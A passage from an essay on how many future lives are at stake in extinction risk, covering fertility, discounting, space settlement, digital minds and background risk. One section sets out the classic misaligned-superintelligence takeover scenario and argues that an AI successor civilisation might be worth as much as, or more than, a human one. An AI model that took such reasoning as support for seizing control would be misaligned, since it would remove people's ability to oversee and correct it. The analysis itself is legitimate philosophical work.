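With 130 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has about 3.9 billion members, so the total is roughly 20 billion. Geruso and Spears's full model, in which fertility falls gradually over this century, gives a slightly higher total, but still fewer than 30 billion births. About 120 billion people have been born so far. On this path, four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born, and three of MacAskill's five million stick figures would remain.

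The exact fertility rate makes surprisingly little difference. At 1.8, the current rate in South America, there would still be only about three figures' worth of future people, and at South Korea's 1.0 there would be two figures' worth. The decline would also be fast by historical standards. At 1.66, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million around 2350, a number last seen in the ninth century.

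With a multiplier of 3 × 10^10, the researcher's microdoom would cause an expected loss of about 30,000 future lives, in addition to the 8,300 deaths among people alive now. With Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the expected loss is a hundred million future lives. The two figures differ only because of different assumptions about how many children people will have.

Geruso and Spears call it silly to follow the curve down to the last couple. They see MacAskill's figure as describing what could happen if humanity overcame every obstacle, and theirs as describing what would happen if people went on having children at rates that are already common. *Depopulation and longtermism*, a later summary of their work, goes further and says that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves.

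Their main evidence comes from 27 countries with good records, where the average number of children that women had over their lifetimes has dropped below 1.9 for some group born since 1950. The average has not risen above two again in any of them. Geruso and Spears can find no mechanism that would make birth rates settle at replacement level, although many people assume they will. Nobody chooses the world average, which results from couples' separate decisions about the size of their own families.

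This is good evidence about the next several decades. It is much weaker evidence about the next several centuries, because the 27 countries have had low fertility for two or three generations at most, during the same period and under many of the same influences. It provides almost no evidence about the million years on which the 10^14 figure depends.

The same difference in timescale affects the objection that groups with large families, such as the Amish, may come to make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility in such groups has been falling too, and that many children leave the group. One study they cite found that differences in fertility between groups raise the overall fertility rate by only about 4% where it is already below three, too little to lift 1.66 to replacement. Another found that a high-fertility minority would need around seven centuries to have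 a major effect on world population.

This is a convincing reply to someone who expects the problem to solve itself by 2300. But seven centuries is less than a thousandth of a million years. A group of one million people that grew by 0.1% a year would reach ten billion in a little over nine thousand years. The group might well lose its customs before then, and Geruso and Spears doubt that a small community's social pressure would still work on hundreds of millions of members. Yet over such a long period it would be rash to rule out every kind of recovery, whether through culture, policy or technology that makes raising children easier.

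The size of the multiplier therefore depends less on the coming decline than on whether and when it stops. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) found that the size of any stable long-run population would depend on when fertility began to rise back towards replacement. If it never did, the world's population would exceed two billion for only about 400 years. If the population instead stabilised at one billion and lasted a million years, there would be around 10^13 future lives, a tenth of the restricted estimate. Bostrom's 10^16 already assumes a population of one billion, so a fall to that level would not reduce it, provided the fall ended there.

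An expected value has to include both permanent population decline and recovery. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. If, pessimistically, fertility never recovers in any of those cases and only 30 billion more people are born, while in the other 10% humanity goes on to have its 10^14 lives, the expected number is about 10^13. Almost all of it comes from the less likely case. Being 90% sure of permanent decline therefore reduces the multiplier by only a factor of ten, unless the assumption about the other 10% is too hopeful.

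It may be too hopeful, because a small population might not survive long enough to recover. Geruso and Spears worry that a few million or a few hundred million people could be too few to sustain a complex economy, which would leave them vulnerable to a disaster that a larger population could withstand. This is a separate extinction risk and, like any other later danger, it would reduce what is at stake in the researcher's microdoom.

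### Discounting the future

All of these totals give a life in the year 500,000 the same weight as a life today. Someone with a pure time preference would give it less. With a yearly rate of 1%, for example, a life that begins a year from now counts for about 1% less than one that begins today, and a life that begins in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000 as much.

If the number of births per year stays constant, adding up these shrinking weights gives a simple result:

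discounted future lives ≈ births per year / yearly discount rate

| Rate of pure time preference | Discounted future lives | Expected harm of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^11 | 130,000 lives |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10^10 | 13,000 lives |
| 3% | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4,300 lives |

The table assumes 130 million births a year forever and leaves out people already alive. At a 1% discount rate, all future generations count for only about one and a half times as much as the present population, and at 3% they count for about half as much. Adding the 8,300 expected deaths among people alive today brings the researcher's expected harm to about 21,000 lives at 1% and 12,600 at 3%.

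Discounting also makes the earlier argument about duration almost irrelevant. At 1% a year, nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the next hundred years and practically all of it from the next thousand, whether humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species or as long as the Earth is habitable. To keep most of the 10^14 lives in the total, the discount rate would have to be no more than about one in a million per year.

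Permanently low fertility reduces the total in a similar way. If births fall by 19% in each thirty-year generation, they fall by about 0.7% a year, and the total is the same as with constant births and a 0.7% discount rate. Low fertility is a prediction about how many people there will be, while pure time preference is a judgement about how much they matter, so someone who holds both has to add the two rates. With a 1% time preference, this brings the total down to about 7.6 billion.

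The case against pure time preference starts by separating it from ordinary reasons to prefer things sooner. A pound is worth more now than in ten years because people expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will do less for them. Greaves and colleagues argue that this reason does not apply to joy or pain. They imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think one should clearly save the two, but discounting well-being at any yearly rate above about 0.8% gives the opposite answer.

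The example works well against discount rates of 1% and 3%, but not against 0.1%, at which one should still save the two. Yet a rate of 0.1% reduces a hundred trillion lives to 130 billion. An opponent of such a low rate would need a case with a much longer delay, such as a choice between preventing one torture now and preventing a thousand in ten thousand years, but intuitions about that case are probably less firm. The more general argument, that a date is not the kind of thing that could make suffering matter less, applies to every rate, however small.

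Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as a near-consensus among moral philosophers and as reasonably widespread among economists. For economists, they cite a survey by Drupp and colleagues of academics with expertise in social discounting, 38% of whom agreed with a zero rate. This makes it a respectable position in economics, but far from a consensus. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument would fail with even a modest positive rate.

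People who do discount often combine two judgements that are better kept apart: how much delay matters, and how much it matters that a person does not exist yet. *Two-Thirds of the World Doesn't Exist Yet* (Szczepanski, 2026), a study of tobacco policy, uses a separate number for each. At a 3% discount rate, someone born in 2120 counts for about a fourteenth as much as someone born in 2030, though neither exists today. With no discounting and a single lower weight for people who do not exist yet, the two would count equally.

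Szczepanski also extended the UN's projections to 2150. In this projection, people live 1.25 trillion years between 2024 and 2150, and 68.3% of those years belong to people not yet born in 2024. A 3% discount rate reduces their share to 38.0%. So someone who counts only the years up to 2150, without discounting for delay or giving less weight to the unborn, would put the researcher's expected harm at about 1.25 million life-years. That is roughly three times the 400,000 or so that belong to people already born in 2024.

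### Partiality towards contemporaries

A person can favour people alive today without thinking that future lives are less valuable in themselves. Most people accept that parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a weaker form of this partiality is justified between contemporaries. Greaves and MacAskill cite the philosophers Kieran Setiya and Andreas Mogensen for models of partiality in which a person's contemporaries count for more than people in the far future. On such a view, people in the year 3000 would have the same reason to favour one another over us.

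How much this reduces the multiplier depends on whether the partiality compounds. If each generation counted for 10% less than the one before, all future generations together would count as much as about ten at full weight, or roughly 40 billion lives. This might make sense within a family, where people tend to care less about their great-grandchildren than about their grandchildren, but it makes less sense for strangers. Someone born in ten thousand years has no closer tie to us than someone born in twenty thousand, so there seems to be little reason to count the second for much less.

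If partiality levels off instead, every person in the far future gets the same reduced weight. For 10^14 future lives to matter no more than the 8.3 billion people alive today, each would have to count about one twelve-thousandth as much as a person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill, citing Mogensen, think that plausible kinds of partiality are unlikely to discount the future enough to defeat their argument. Even a weight of one hundredth, which seems extreme, would leave the multiplier at 10^12 and the researcher's expected harm at a million lives.

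## Adding space settlement and digital minds

All of these totals leave out space settlement and digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers and whose lives matter about as much as human ones. Either possibility can change the estimate even if it is unlikely. On the figures below, a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the Solar System would make the multiplier ten thousand times larger.

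### What a century of delay would cost

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out how many lives humanity forgoes for every century that it puts off settling the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes our own. He took the supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on the resources of one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives the number of human-like minds that could run at once:

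10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per star / 10^17 operations per mind = 10^38 minds

If each mind lives for a hundred years, that is 10^38 lives a century. Bostrom also gave a figure that doesn't depend on computers being conscious. With 10^10 biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and every second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

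These numbers are the lives lost by starting a century late, so they understate the loss from extinction, which would remove every century in which anyone would have lived there. If the settlements lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, the totals would be 10^45 digital lives or 10^30 biological ones.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on this difference. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over ten million years. By this estimate, the researcher's microdoom does as much expected harm as delaying settlement by more than a thousand years. To offset it, she would have to bring settlement forward by that much, whereas bringing superintelligence forward by about 70 minutes was enough when only people alive now counted.

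### Six possible futures

Bostrom estimated how many people could exist, which is different from how many one should expect. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) tried to estimate the expected number by working out a total for each of several possible futures. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* reproduces six of these totals. The last column of the table shows how much each future would add to the expected number of lives if it had a probability of 0.01%.

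| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives | Added at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^10 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^23 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^32 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10^41 |

Newberry bases the population estimates mostly on available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies the Earth's population by two billion to get about 2 × 10^19 people. Most of them would live in artificial habitats in space, since the planets have far too little room. For digital minds, he assumes that 1% of the Sun's output powers them and that each uses about 20 watts, as a human brain does. For the Milky Way, he multiplies these populations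 by the number of stars in the galaxy. The longest duration he uses is the roughly ten trillion years until new stars stop forming.

One row of the table gives 10^25 where it should give 10^30, the product of 10^19 people per star and the 10^11 stars in the galaxy. With this corrected, Newberry's method gives 10^41 total lives for the biological Milky Way instead of 10^36. Greaves and MacAskill repeated the lower figure, but this doesn't affect their argument because they go on to use a much smaller number. Still, it is a little worrying that a table like this can be off by a factor of 100,000 without any row looking wrong.

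Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates agree more closely for digital minds than for biological people. Bostrom's assumptions about computing power imply 10^25 digital minds per star, and Newberry's assumptions about energy imply 10^23, a factor of 100 less. For biological people, Bostrom estimates 10^10 per star and Newberry about a billion times more, because Bostrom assumes something like an Earth around each star and Newberry assumes a civilisation that captures all the star's light.

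### Why the largest scenario sets the average

When scenarios differ by many orders of magnitude, the expected number of lives is practically equal to the largest contribution from any single scenario. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone with a 0.01% credence that biological humanity will settle the Milky Way to its full capacity. That possibility contributes 10^32 lives. If the person is otherwise certain that humanity will stay on Earth, the other 99.99% contributes 10^14, which is negligible by comparison.

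Even a tiny probability of space settlement leaves a huge expected number of future lives. Someone who thinks the chance of filling the galaxy is one in a trillion still gets 10^24 expected lives from that possibility. This is also Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. They think any reasonable estimate must be at least this high and should be much higher, but 10^24 is enough for their argument. A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling only the Solar System with biological people would give the same number.

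Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological people fill the Solar System, and no chance of wider settlement or digital minds. They include it for readers who worry that the main estimate depends on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. (Some people object separately to letting tiny probabilities count in this way at all.) The researcher's expected harm is a trillion lives with the low estimate and a million times that with the main estimate.

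Newberry's own average is about 10^30, a million times higher than the main estimate. The two differ mostly because Newberry was trying to estimate the true expected size of the future, while Greaves and MacAskill wanted a number that few people could call too high. But even 10^30 looks low given Newberry's arguments. He calls expansion across the Milky Way highly plausible once humanity has settled the Solar System, and a 1% credence in the biological version would add 10^34 lives to the average. His full table also includes settlement of other galaxies, with up to 10^54 lives. The average can be 10^30 only if the chance of that 10^54-life future is at most one in 10^24.

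He also considers an extreme sceptic who thinks humanity has no chance of settling the galaxy and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, and who expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. He reports that this person should still expect 10^28 lives, but the inputs he lists multiply to about 10^23, a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill consider the lowest reasonable estimate.

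### How much the large numbers can bear

The case for taking these futures seriously is that there is no known physical obstacle to them. The Voyager probes have already left the Solar System with fairly weak engines. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers whether they would be more surprised to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Most people would probably be more surprised to win the lottery, which suggests that their credence in such a spread is above one in many millions.

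That is a decent argument for giving some probability to interstellar settlement. It supports the numbers in the table much less, because they assume that civilisation fills every star system to capacity and stays that way for up to ten trillion years. A few thousand people living around each of a dozen stars would fit the thought experiment but add almost nothing to the multiplier. Low fertility could also keep settlements small. It is less of an obstacle for digital minds, which could be copied in any number, so the largest rows depend heavily on whether such minds are possible.

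Greaves and MacAskill point out that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for consciousness in a computer. Recent progress in AI makes very capable digital systems plausible, but a capable system need not be conscious, so Newberry treats digital persons as somewhat less likely than general AI. Even if digital systems are conscious, it may not make sense to count them in units of human lives. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment?* notes that digital beings might be practically immortal, easy to copy, and capable of much stronger pleasure and pain than we are. They might even form swarms in which the individual is not what matters. Newberry counts in "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit will stay meaningful for trillions of years.

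The Doomsday Argument is a statistical objection to all of the large totals. It starts from the idea that each of us should expect a fairly ordinary place in the order of all human births. If my place is random, the chance that I am among the first thousandth of all people is one in a thousand. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so the chance that the total will exceed 120 trillion is also one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, the chance that it will reach 10^24 is about one in eight trillion.

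Newberry replies that a distribution of this shape has an infinite average, so that even a believer in the argument should expect a vast future. This works only if there is no limit to how many people could ever live. If there is a limit, the expected total is

births so far × (1 + ln(limit / births so far))

where ln is the natural logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Taking the limit to be 10^54, the largest number in Newberry's table, gives an expected total of only about 10^13, a tenth of the restricted estimate for Earth.

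His other replies are better. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether the Doomsday Argument is sound, and that one popular response cancels it exactly. It holds that the more people there are in total, the more likely any particular person is to be one of them, so my existence favours a large total by just as much as my early place counts against it. He adds that the argument supplies at most a starting point, which other evidence about the future can change. Someone who rejects the cancelling principle would need a great deal of such evidence to raise the probability from one in eight trillion to a respectable level.

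### What an AI catastrophe would remove

Even if a pandemic killed everyone, space might not stay empty, although every multiplier so far has been based on the assumption that it would. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill suggests that something else would probably take our place. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years available. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in a quarter of cases. If these other civilisations would be about as good as ours, preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than it would be if space were certain to stay empty without us.

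With AI, the replacement would already be here. Greaves and MacAskill note that in the classic account of an AI takeover, the superintelligence goes on to settle the stars itself, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. It would find a large workforce useful too. The workers would probably be AIs, and if these had moral status, their lives would belong in the calculation along with everyone else's. The loss is then the difference between two very large futures:

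expected harm = probability shift × (value of the human future − value of the AI future)

Suppose the human future is worth 10^24 good lives. The table shows the long-run effect of the researcher's microdoom, leaving out the 8,300 expected deaths among people alive now.

| Value of the AI future, compared with the human one | Long-run loss if it happens | Expected effect of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
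| −50% (more suffering than happiness) | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^18 lives lost |
| 0% | 10^24 | 10^18 lives lost |
| 50% | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^17 lives lost |
| 120% | −2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^17 lives gained |

Raising the AI future's value from 0% to 50% of the human future's only halves the harm, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties. Raising it above 100% turns the harm into a benefit so large that the deaths of everyone now alive would make no visible difference to the sum. The 8,300 deaths would matter as much as the long-run term only if the two futures matched in value to about one part in a hundred trillion. So anyone who uses the full 10^24 as a multiplier is assuming, intentionally or not, that the AI future has no value.

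An estimate of that value can depend mostly on a small chance that the AI future would be far better than ours. Someone might give a 70% chance that the AI future would be worthless, a 20% chance that it would be half as good as ours, and a 10% chance that it would be one and a half times as good. Its expected value is then 25% of ours, and the researcher's expected harm is 7.5 × 10^17 lives. But if the same person allows a 1% chance that the AI future would be a hundred times as good as ours, that possibility alone adds 100% of our future's value, and the expected harm becomes an expected gain.

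A hundredfold difference is plausible on Newberry's figures, because his digital Milky Way holds a billion times as many lives as his biological one. If humans would have kept the galaxy for a modest number of biological people, while AIs would have filled it with digital minds, the AI future could be better overall even if each life in it was barely worth living. The same reasoning took the multiplier from 10^14 to 10^24, and it's hard to see how someone could accept it there and reject it here. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the reasoning in both places.

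The distinction between takeover and extinction also matters less here than when the estimate counts only future generations on Earth. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but keeps some humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas. If it left them the whole Earth for a million years, that would save 10^14 of the 10^24 lives at stake, or one in ten billion.

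### Whether AI successors would have good lives

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that an AI future would be worth nothing. It suggests that people may be picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or an alien mind with random preferences. The evidence that this image is widespread comes from a Twitter poll and is weak, but the post's challenge doesn't depend on it. An AI civilisation might contain beings that want things, enjoy getting them and care how their lives go. Human control doesn't guarantee a better result, since very few humans devote their resources to maximising total wellbeing.

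However, AIs might care about achieving certain outcomes and not about having experiences. Any happiness in their civilisation would then be a by-product, and there would probably be far less of it than in a civilisation that was trying to produce it. There might also be suffering. Pain evolved in animals because it steers behaviour effectively, and an AI that was indifferent to pain might build workers that feel it for the same reason.

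A good deal therefore depends on whether anyone in the future, human or AI, would deliberately try to do what is best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if different beings had plenty of time and help to think about ethics. Hardly any of them might agree. Humans might agree with one another while AIs and aliens reached different views. Or a good share of humans, aliens and AIs might reach similar views and act on them.

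The middle possibility, that humans would converge on a view of which future is best but AIs would not, is the popular one, and the one under which an AI takeover is worst compared with human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less plausible than it looks. Being human is a weak basis for agreeing on exactly which future is best, so if humans do converge, it is probably because the arguments, or good experiences themselves, would lead any intelligent being to the same view. AIs might then reach that view too. If nobody converges, most futures run by other humans would also be poor by any one person's standards.

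Either way, the gap between the human future and the AI future shrinks. MacAskill doesn't go this far in his own estimates, where he counts misaligned takeover as a future of roughly zero value. He also suspects that most readers will judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. He argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that this is a judgement about the quality of two civilisations, so people who think the quality of the far future is unpredictable aren't justified in making it.

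A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* expects that solving alignment would bring nearly the best possible future and that failing to solve it would kill everyone. The commenter adds that an AI expanding at close to the speed of light could wipe out alien civilisations before they developed. On that view, the multiplier should be higher for an AI catastrophe than for a pandemic, because a pandemic would not stop alien civilisations from developing.

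None of this evidence is strong enough to determine a number. The arguments for giving an AI future some positive value seem reasonable, and they might justify cutting the multiplier by a half or even by nine-tenths. Claiming that an AI future would be better than the human one needs much more support than our inability to rule it out. But the calculation multiplies whatever probability we assign by the value at stake, regardless of how well supported that probability is.

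### How good the human future would be

Counting 10^24 lives as a loss presupposes that they would be good lives. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, arguing that people commonly suppose most human lives are worth living even now, and that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life.

This defence is fair for human lives, but a civilisation that is good for its members can still be terrible for others. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) points to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, and thinks their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. Modern societies can afford to end this suffering but have chosen not to.

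Digital minds could be in the animals' position on a far larger scale. In Newberry's digital scenarios, almost everyone is a digital mind, so the value of the future depends almost entirely on how they live. If they have the legal status of software, their owners could do as they liked with them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Methods that keep AIs obedient might therefore protect the human future but make it less valuable, because the AIs could be mistreated.

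How much suffering would it take to make that future bad overall? In a footnote, MacAskill suggests that, given our uncertainty about ethics, suffering should get perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness. Suppose that every future life is either good or bad to the same degree, and that bad lives get a weight of w. The total becomes negative when the share of bad lives is above

1 / (1 + w)

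If good and bad lives get equal weight, more than half of all future lives would have to be bad for extinction to count as an improvement. If bad lives get four times the weight of good ones, the threshold falls to 20%, and at ten times it is about 9%. Someone using a weight of ten would therefore have to count extinction as a slight improvement if one future life in ten were as bad as each of the other nine was good.

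MacAskill expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberately created suffering. But *Convergence and Compromise* discusses one way a future with decent intentions could still go badly. If groups with different values bargain over resources, one might threaten to create things that another finds horrible, such as large numbers of mistreated animals, and sometimes carry out the threat. On views that give suffering extra weight, this could destroy most of the value of the future even if it used only a small fraction of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into this closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it for fear of giving people ideas.

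Even if humanity avoids disaster, its future might be good but far below its potential. MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into the probability that we survive this century and the quality of the future if we do, measured against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. He put that quality at less than 1% in *What We Owe the Future* and now estimates it at 5–10%.

The pessimism comes largely from *No Easy Eutopia*, another essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, which treats the value of a future as the product of many factors. A civilisation might get nearly everything right and still lose most of its potential value through one mistake about what makes lives go well, how to treat digital beings or who gets the resources of space. For example, if a future scored 60% on each of five factors, the product would be about 8%. The essay describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred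 billion people at a time, all free and very happy. On the total view, even this would achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that a settled galaxy could.

Multiplying 10^24 lives by 5% or 10% would be a mistake without first checking what the 10^24 represents. MacAskill's percentage is relative to the best feasible future, so it applies to a figure that describes that future, such as a galaxy full of excellent lives. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is an average over many scenarios, most of them much smaller, and a life that falls far short of the best possible may still be very good. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes the similar point that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might be at least as good as our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

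Even where the correction applies, it reduces the multiplier only ten- or twentyfold. The quality of the future matters more when one asks what else the researcher might be changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts:

(change in survival probability × quality) + (survival probability × change in quality)

The first part multiplies the change in survival probability by the original quality, and the second multiplies the change in quality by the survival probability after the action. With MacAskill's illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival and a quality of 10%, the researcher's microdoom lowers the expected value of the future by one ten-millionth of the value of the best feasible future. If her work also raised the quality of the surviving future from 10% to 10.0000125%, for example by making it slightly more likely that digital minds would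 be well treated, the two effects would cancel. The running example stipulates only the microdoom, but real research could easily change both survival and quality, and nobody has a way of measuring changes that small.

MacAskill adds that a world in which a small change in risk decides whether humanity survives is more likely than most to be badly coordinated, badly led or still in danger from something else. The future that the researcher puts at risk is therefore probably worth less than the average future in which humanity survives.

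## Correcting for the risks that would remain

If humanity survives AI, it could still die out in an engineered pandemic two centuries later, or from a danger nobody has thought of yet. This background risk affects the multiplier because extinction takes away only the future humanity would otherwise have had. If something else would have killed everyone 400 years later, an AI catastrophe shortens human history by 400 years, not a million.

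The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many of the best-known estimates get this wrong. One of the mistakes is to run together the risk in a single century and the cumulative risk, which is the chance that extinction happens at some point over a long period. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

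1 − (1 − r)^N

If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

Bostrom used his figure of 10^16 future lives to argue that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this argument makes sense only for the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk at 15–20% for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. People alive today may be able to make this century and perhaps the next few safer, but they have little influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

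The researcher's microdoom likewise changes only this century's risk, so the multiplier depends on how long humanity could expect to last if it survived the century.

### What surviving this century secures

Suppose that v people live in each later century and that each of those centuries carries an extinction risk of r. Humanity gets through the first of them with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century's lives count only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected number of future lives is

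v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The total is finite because each term is smaller than the previous one by the same factor. Thorstad took this model from the philosopher Toby Ord and from Thomas Adamczewski, and extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The table uses ten billion lives per century, as in the restricted estimate for Earth.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Future lives lost | Expected harm of one microdoom |
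|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | 40,000 lives |
| 1% | about 10^12 | 1 million lives |
| 0.01% | 10^14 | 100 million lives |
| One in a million | 10^16 | 10 billion lives |

At 20%, the number of future lives at stake is only about five times the present population. The researcher's expected harm is then 40,000 future lives on top of the 8,300 deaths among people alive now.

The restricted estimate of 10^14 corresponds to a risk of 0.01% in every century. This is also Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone over the next century, which Thorstad cites in another paper, *High risk, low reward*. But Ord puts the risk from all causes this century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, the multiplier would be 5 × 10^10. Anyone who accepts one in six for this century and 10^14 for the future therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to fall by a factor of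 more than 1,600.

Background risk works much like a discount rate. A 20% risk per century is about 0.22% a year, and it reduces the expected value of the future about as much as pure time preference at the same rate would. Unlike time preference, it applies even if a life in the year 3000 matters exactly as much as one today, because there is a chance that nobody will be alive then.

Correcting for the remaining risks reduces the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive, but not the number of people who could live in each one. On Newberry's figure of 10^19 people per century in a full Solar System, a constant 20% risk per century reduces the total from 10^27 lives to 4 × 10^19. That is too high, because nobody has settled the Solar System yet. If filling it takes 5,000 years, with the same risk in each century, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of getting that far, but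 the expected number of lives is still about 6 × 10^14. A high constant risk is therefore not enough reason to reject the cosmic multipliers. One also has to doubt that people or digital minds would ever fill the space available.

The third mistake Thorstad identifies concerns that doubt. Writers often assume that populations will grow to whatever size a region can support, but permanently low fertility could leave fewer than 30 billion people still to be born. He adds that a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney favours spending on survival over global health only if the extinction risk is below 1.34% a century, and that this threshold would fall to about 0.145% if settlers took a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on.

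### A biosecurity estimate before and after

Thorstad tried the correction on an influential calculation about engineered diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, supposed that $250 billion would bring health systems everywhere up to international standards for a century. They guessed that this would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological weapons (a relative cut, not an absolute one). With ten billion people alive for over a million years, extinction would cost about 10^16 life-years. The cost of saving one of them is

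cost / (catastrophes expected per century × life-years lost in each × share of risk removed)

No disease has come close to wiping out humanity, so they estimated the number of catastrophes in three rough ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. They based another estimate on the risk of accident or misuse in research on dangerous pathogens, assuming that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. For the last, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

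Thorstad recalculated all three with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, first for a programme that reduces biological risk in every future century, and then for one that reduces it only in this century.

| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | Corrected, protection in every century | Corrected, protection in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $50–$200 | $250–$1,000 |
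| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a single century of protection. Its costs are about 2,000 times the original ones. They had counted on 10,000 more centuries, whereas at a 20% risk humanity can expect only about five, including this one. (Thorstad also copied the low end of the survey range as 0.005 catastrophes per century instead of 0.0005. The highest corrected costs in the first row should therefore be $2,000 and $10,000, which helps his argument.)

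Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. Most of the estimates beat it before the correction, but none in the last column does. This change matters a lot to a donor choosing between causes, but less to a rich country's health ministry. Such countries usually consider anything under $100,000 per year of healthy life reasonable, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and two of the three corrected ranges still meet that standard.

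The size of the correction depends almost entirely on the 20% background risk. If that risk were 1%, the costs in the last column would be about twenty times lower, and the estimate from past wars and attacks would be $1,800–$5,000.

### Why more danger means a smaller loss

In this model, preventing a catastrophe matters less the more dangerous later centuries are. A microdoom eliminates 25 times as many expected future lives when each later century carries a 1% risk of extinction as when each carries a 20% risk.

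*High risk, low reward* explains this with two cases. In one, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will probably live a long and happy life if you survive it. In the other, you face the same daily risk for a whole year. In the first case, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. In the second, you will almost certainly die within the year whatever you do, so you might do better spending the money on enjoying the time you have.

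The effect is weaker when a person's contribution is a share of the total risk instead of a fixed microdoom. Suppose the researcher accounts for 1/100,000 of this century's extinction risk, and every later century is as dangerous as this one. Doubling the risk doubles the risk she adds but halves the expected number of future lives, so her expected harm stays at about 100,000 lives, including those lived in the rest of this century, whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

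Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate have made arguments that support their opponents. Without further assumptions, if humanity's situation is as desperate as they say, preventing any one catastrophe is less valuable. By the same arithmetic, a contributor who says that something else would have killed us soon anyway has a fair point about future generations, but not about people alive now.

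But the formula uses the risk in later centuries, which may differ from the risk in this one. Someone can believe that this century is extremely dangerous and that later ones will be safe. On that view, the weekend is the right comparison, and the loss from extinction now is as large as it was before the correction.

### If the danger is temporary

The time of perils hypothesis holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might go through such a period after inventing technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that only some would survive it. Ord and others have since used the idea to argue that reducing extinction risk is important.

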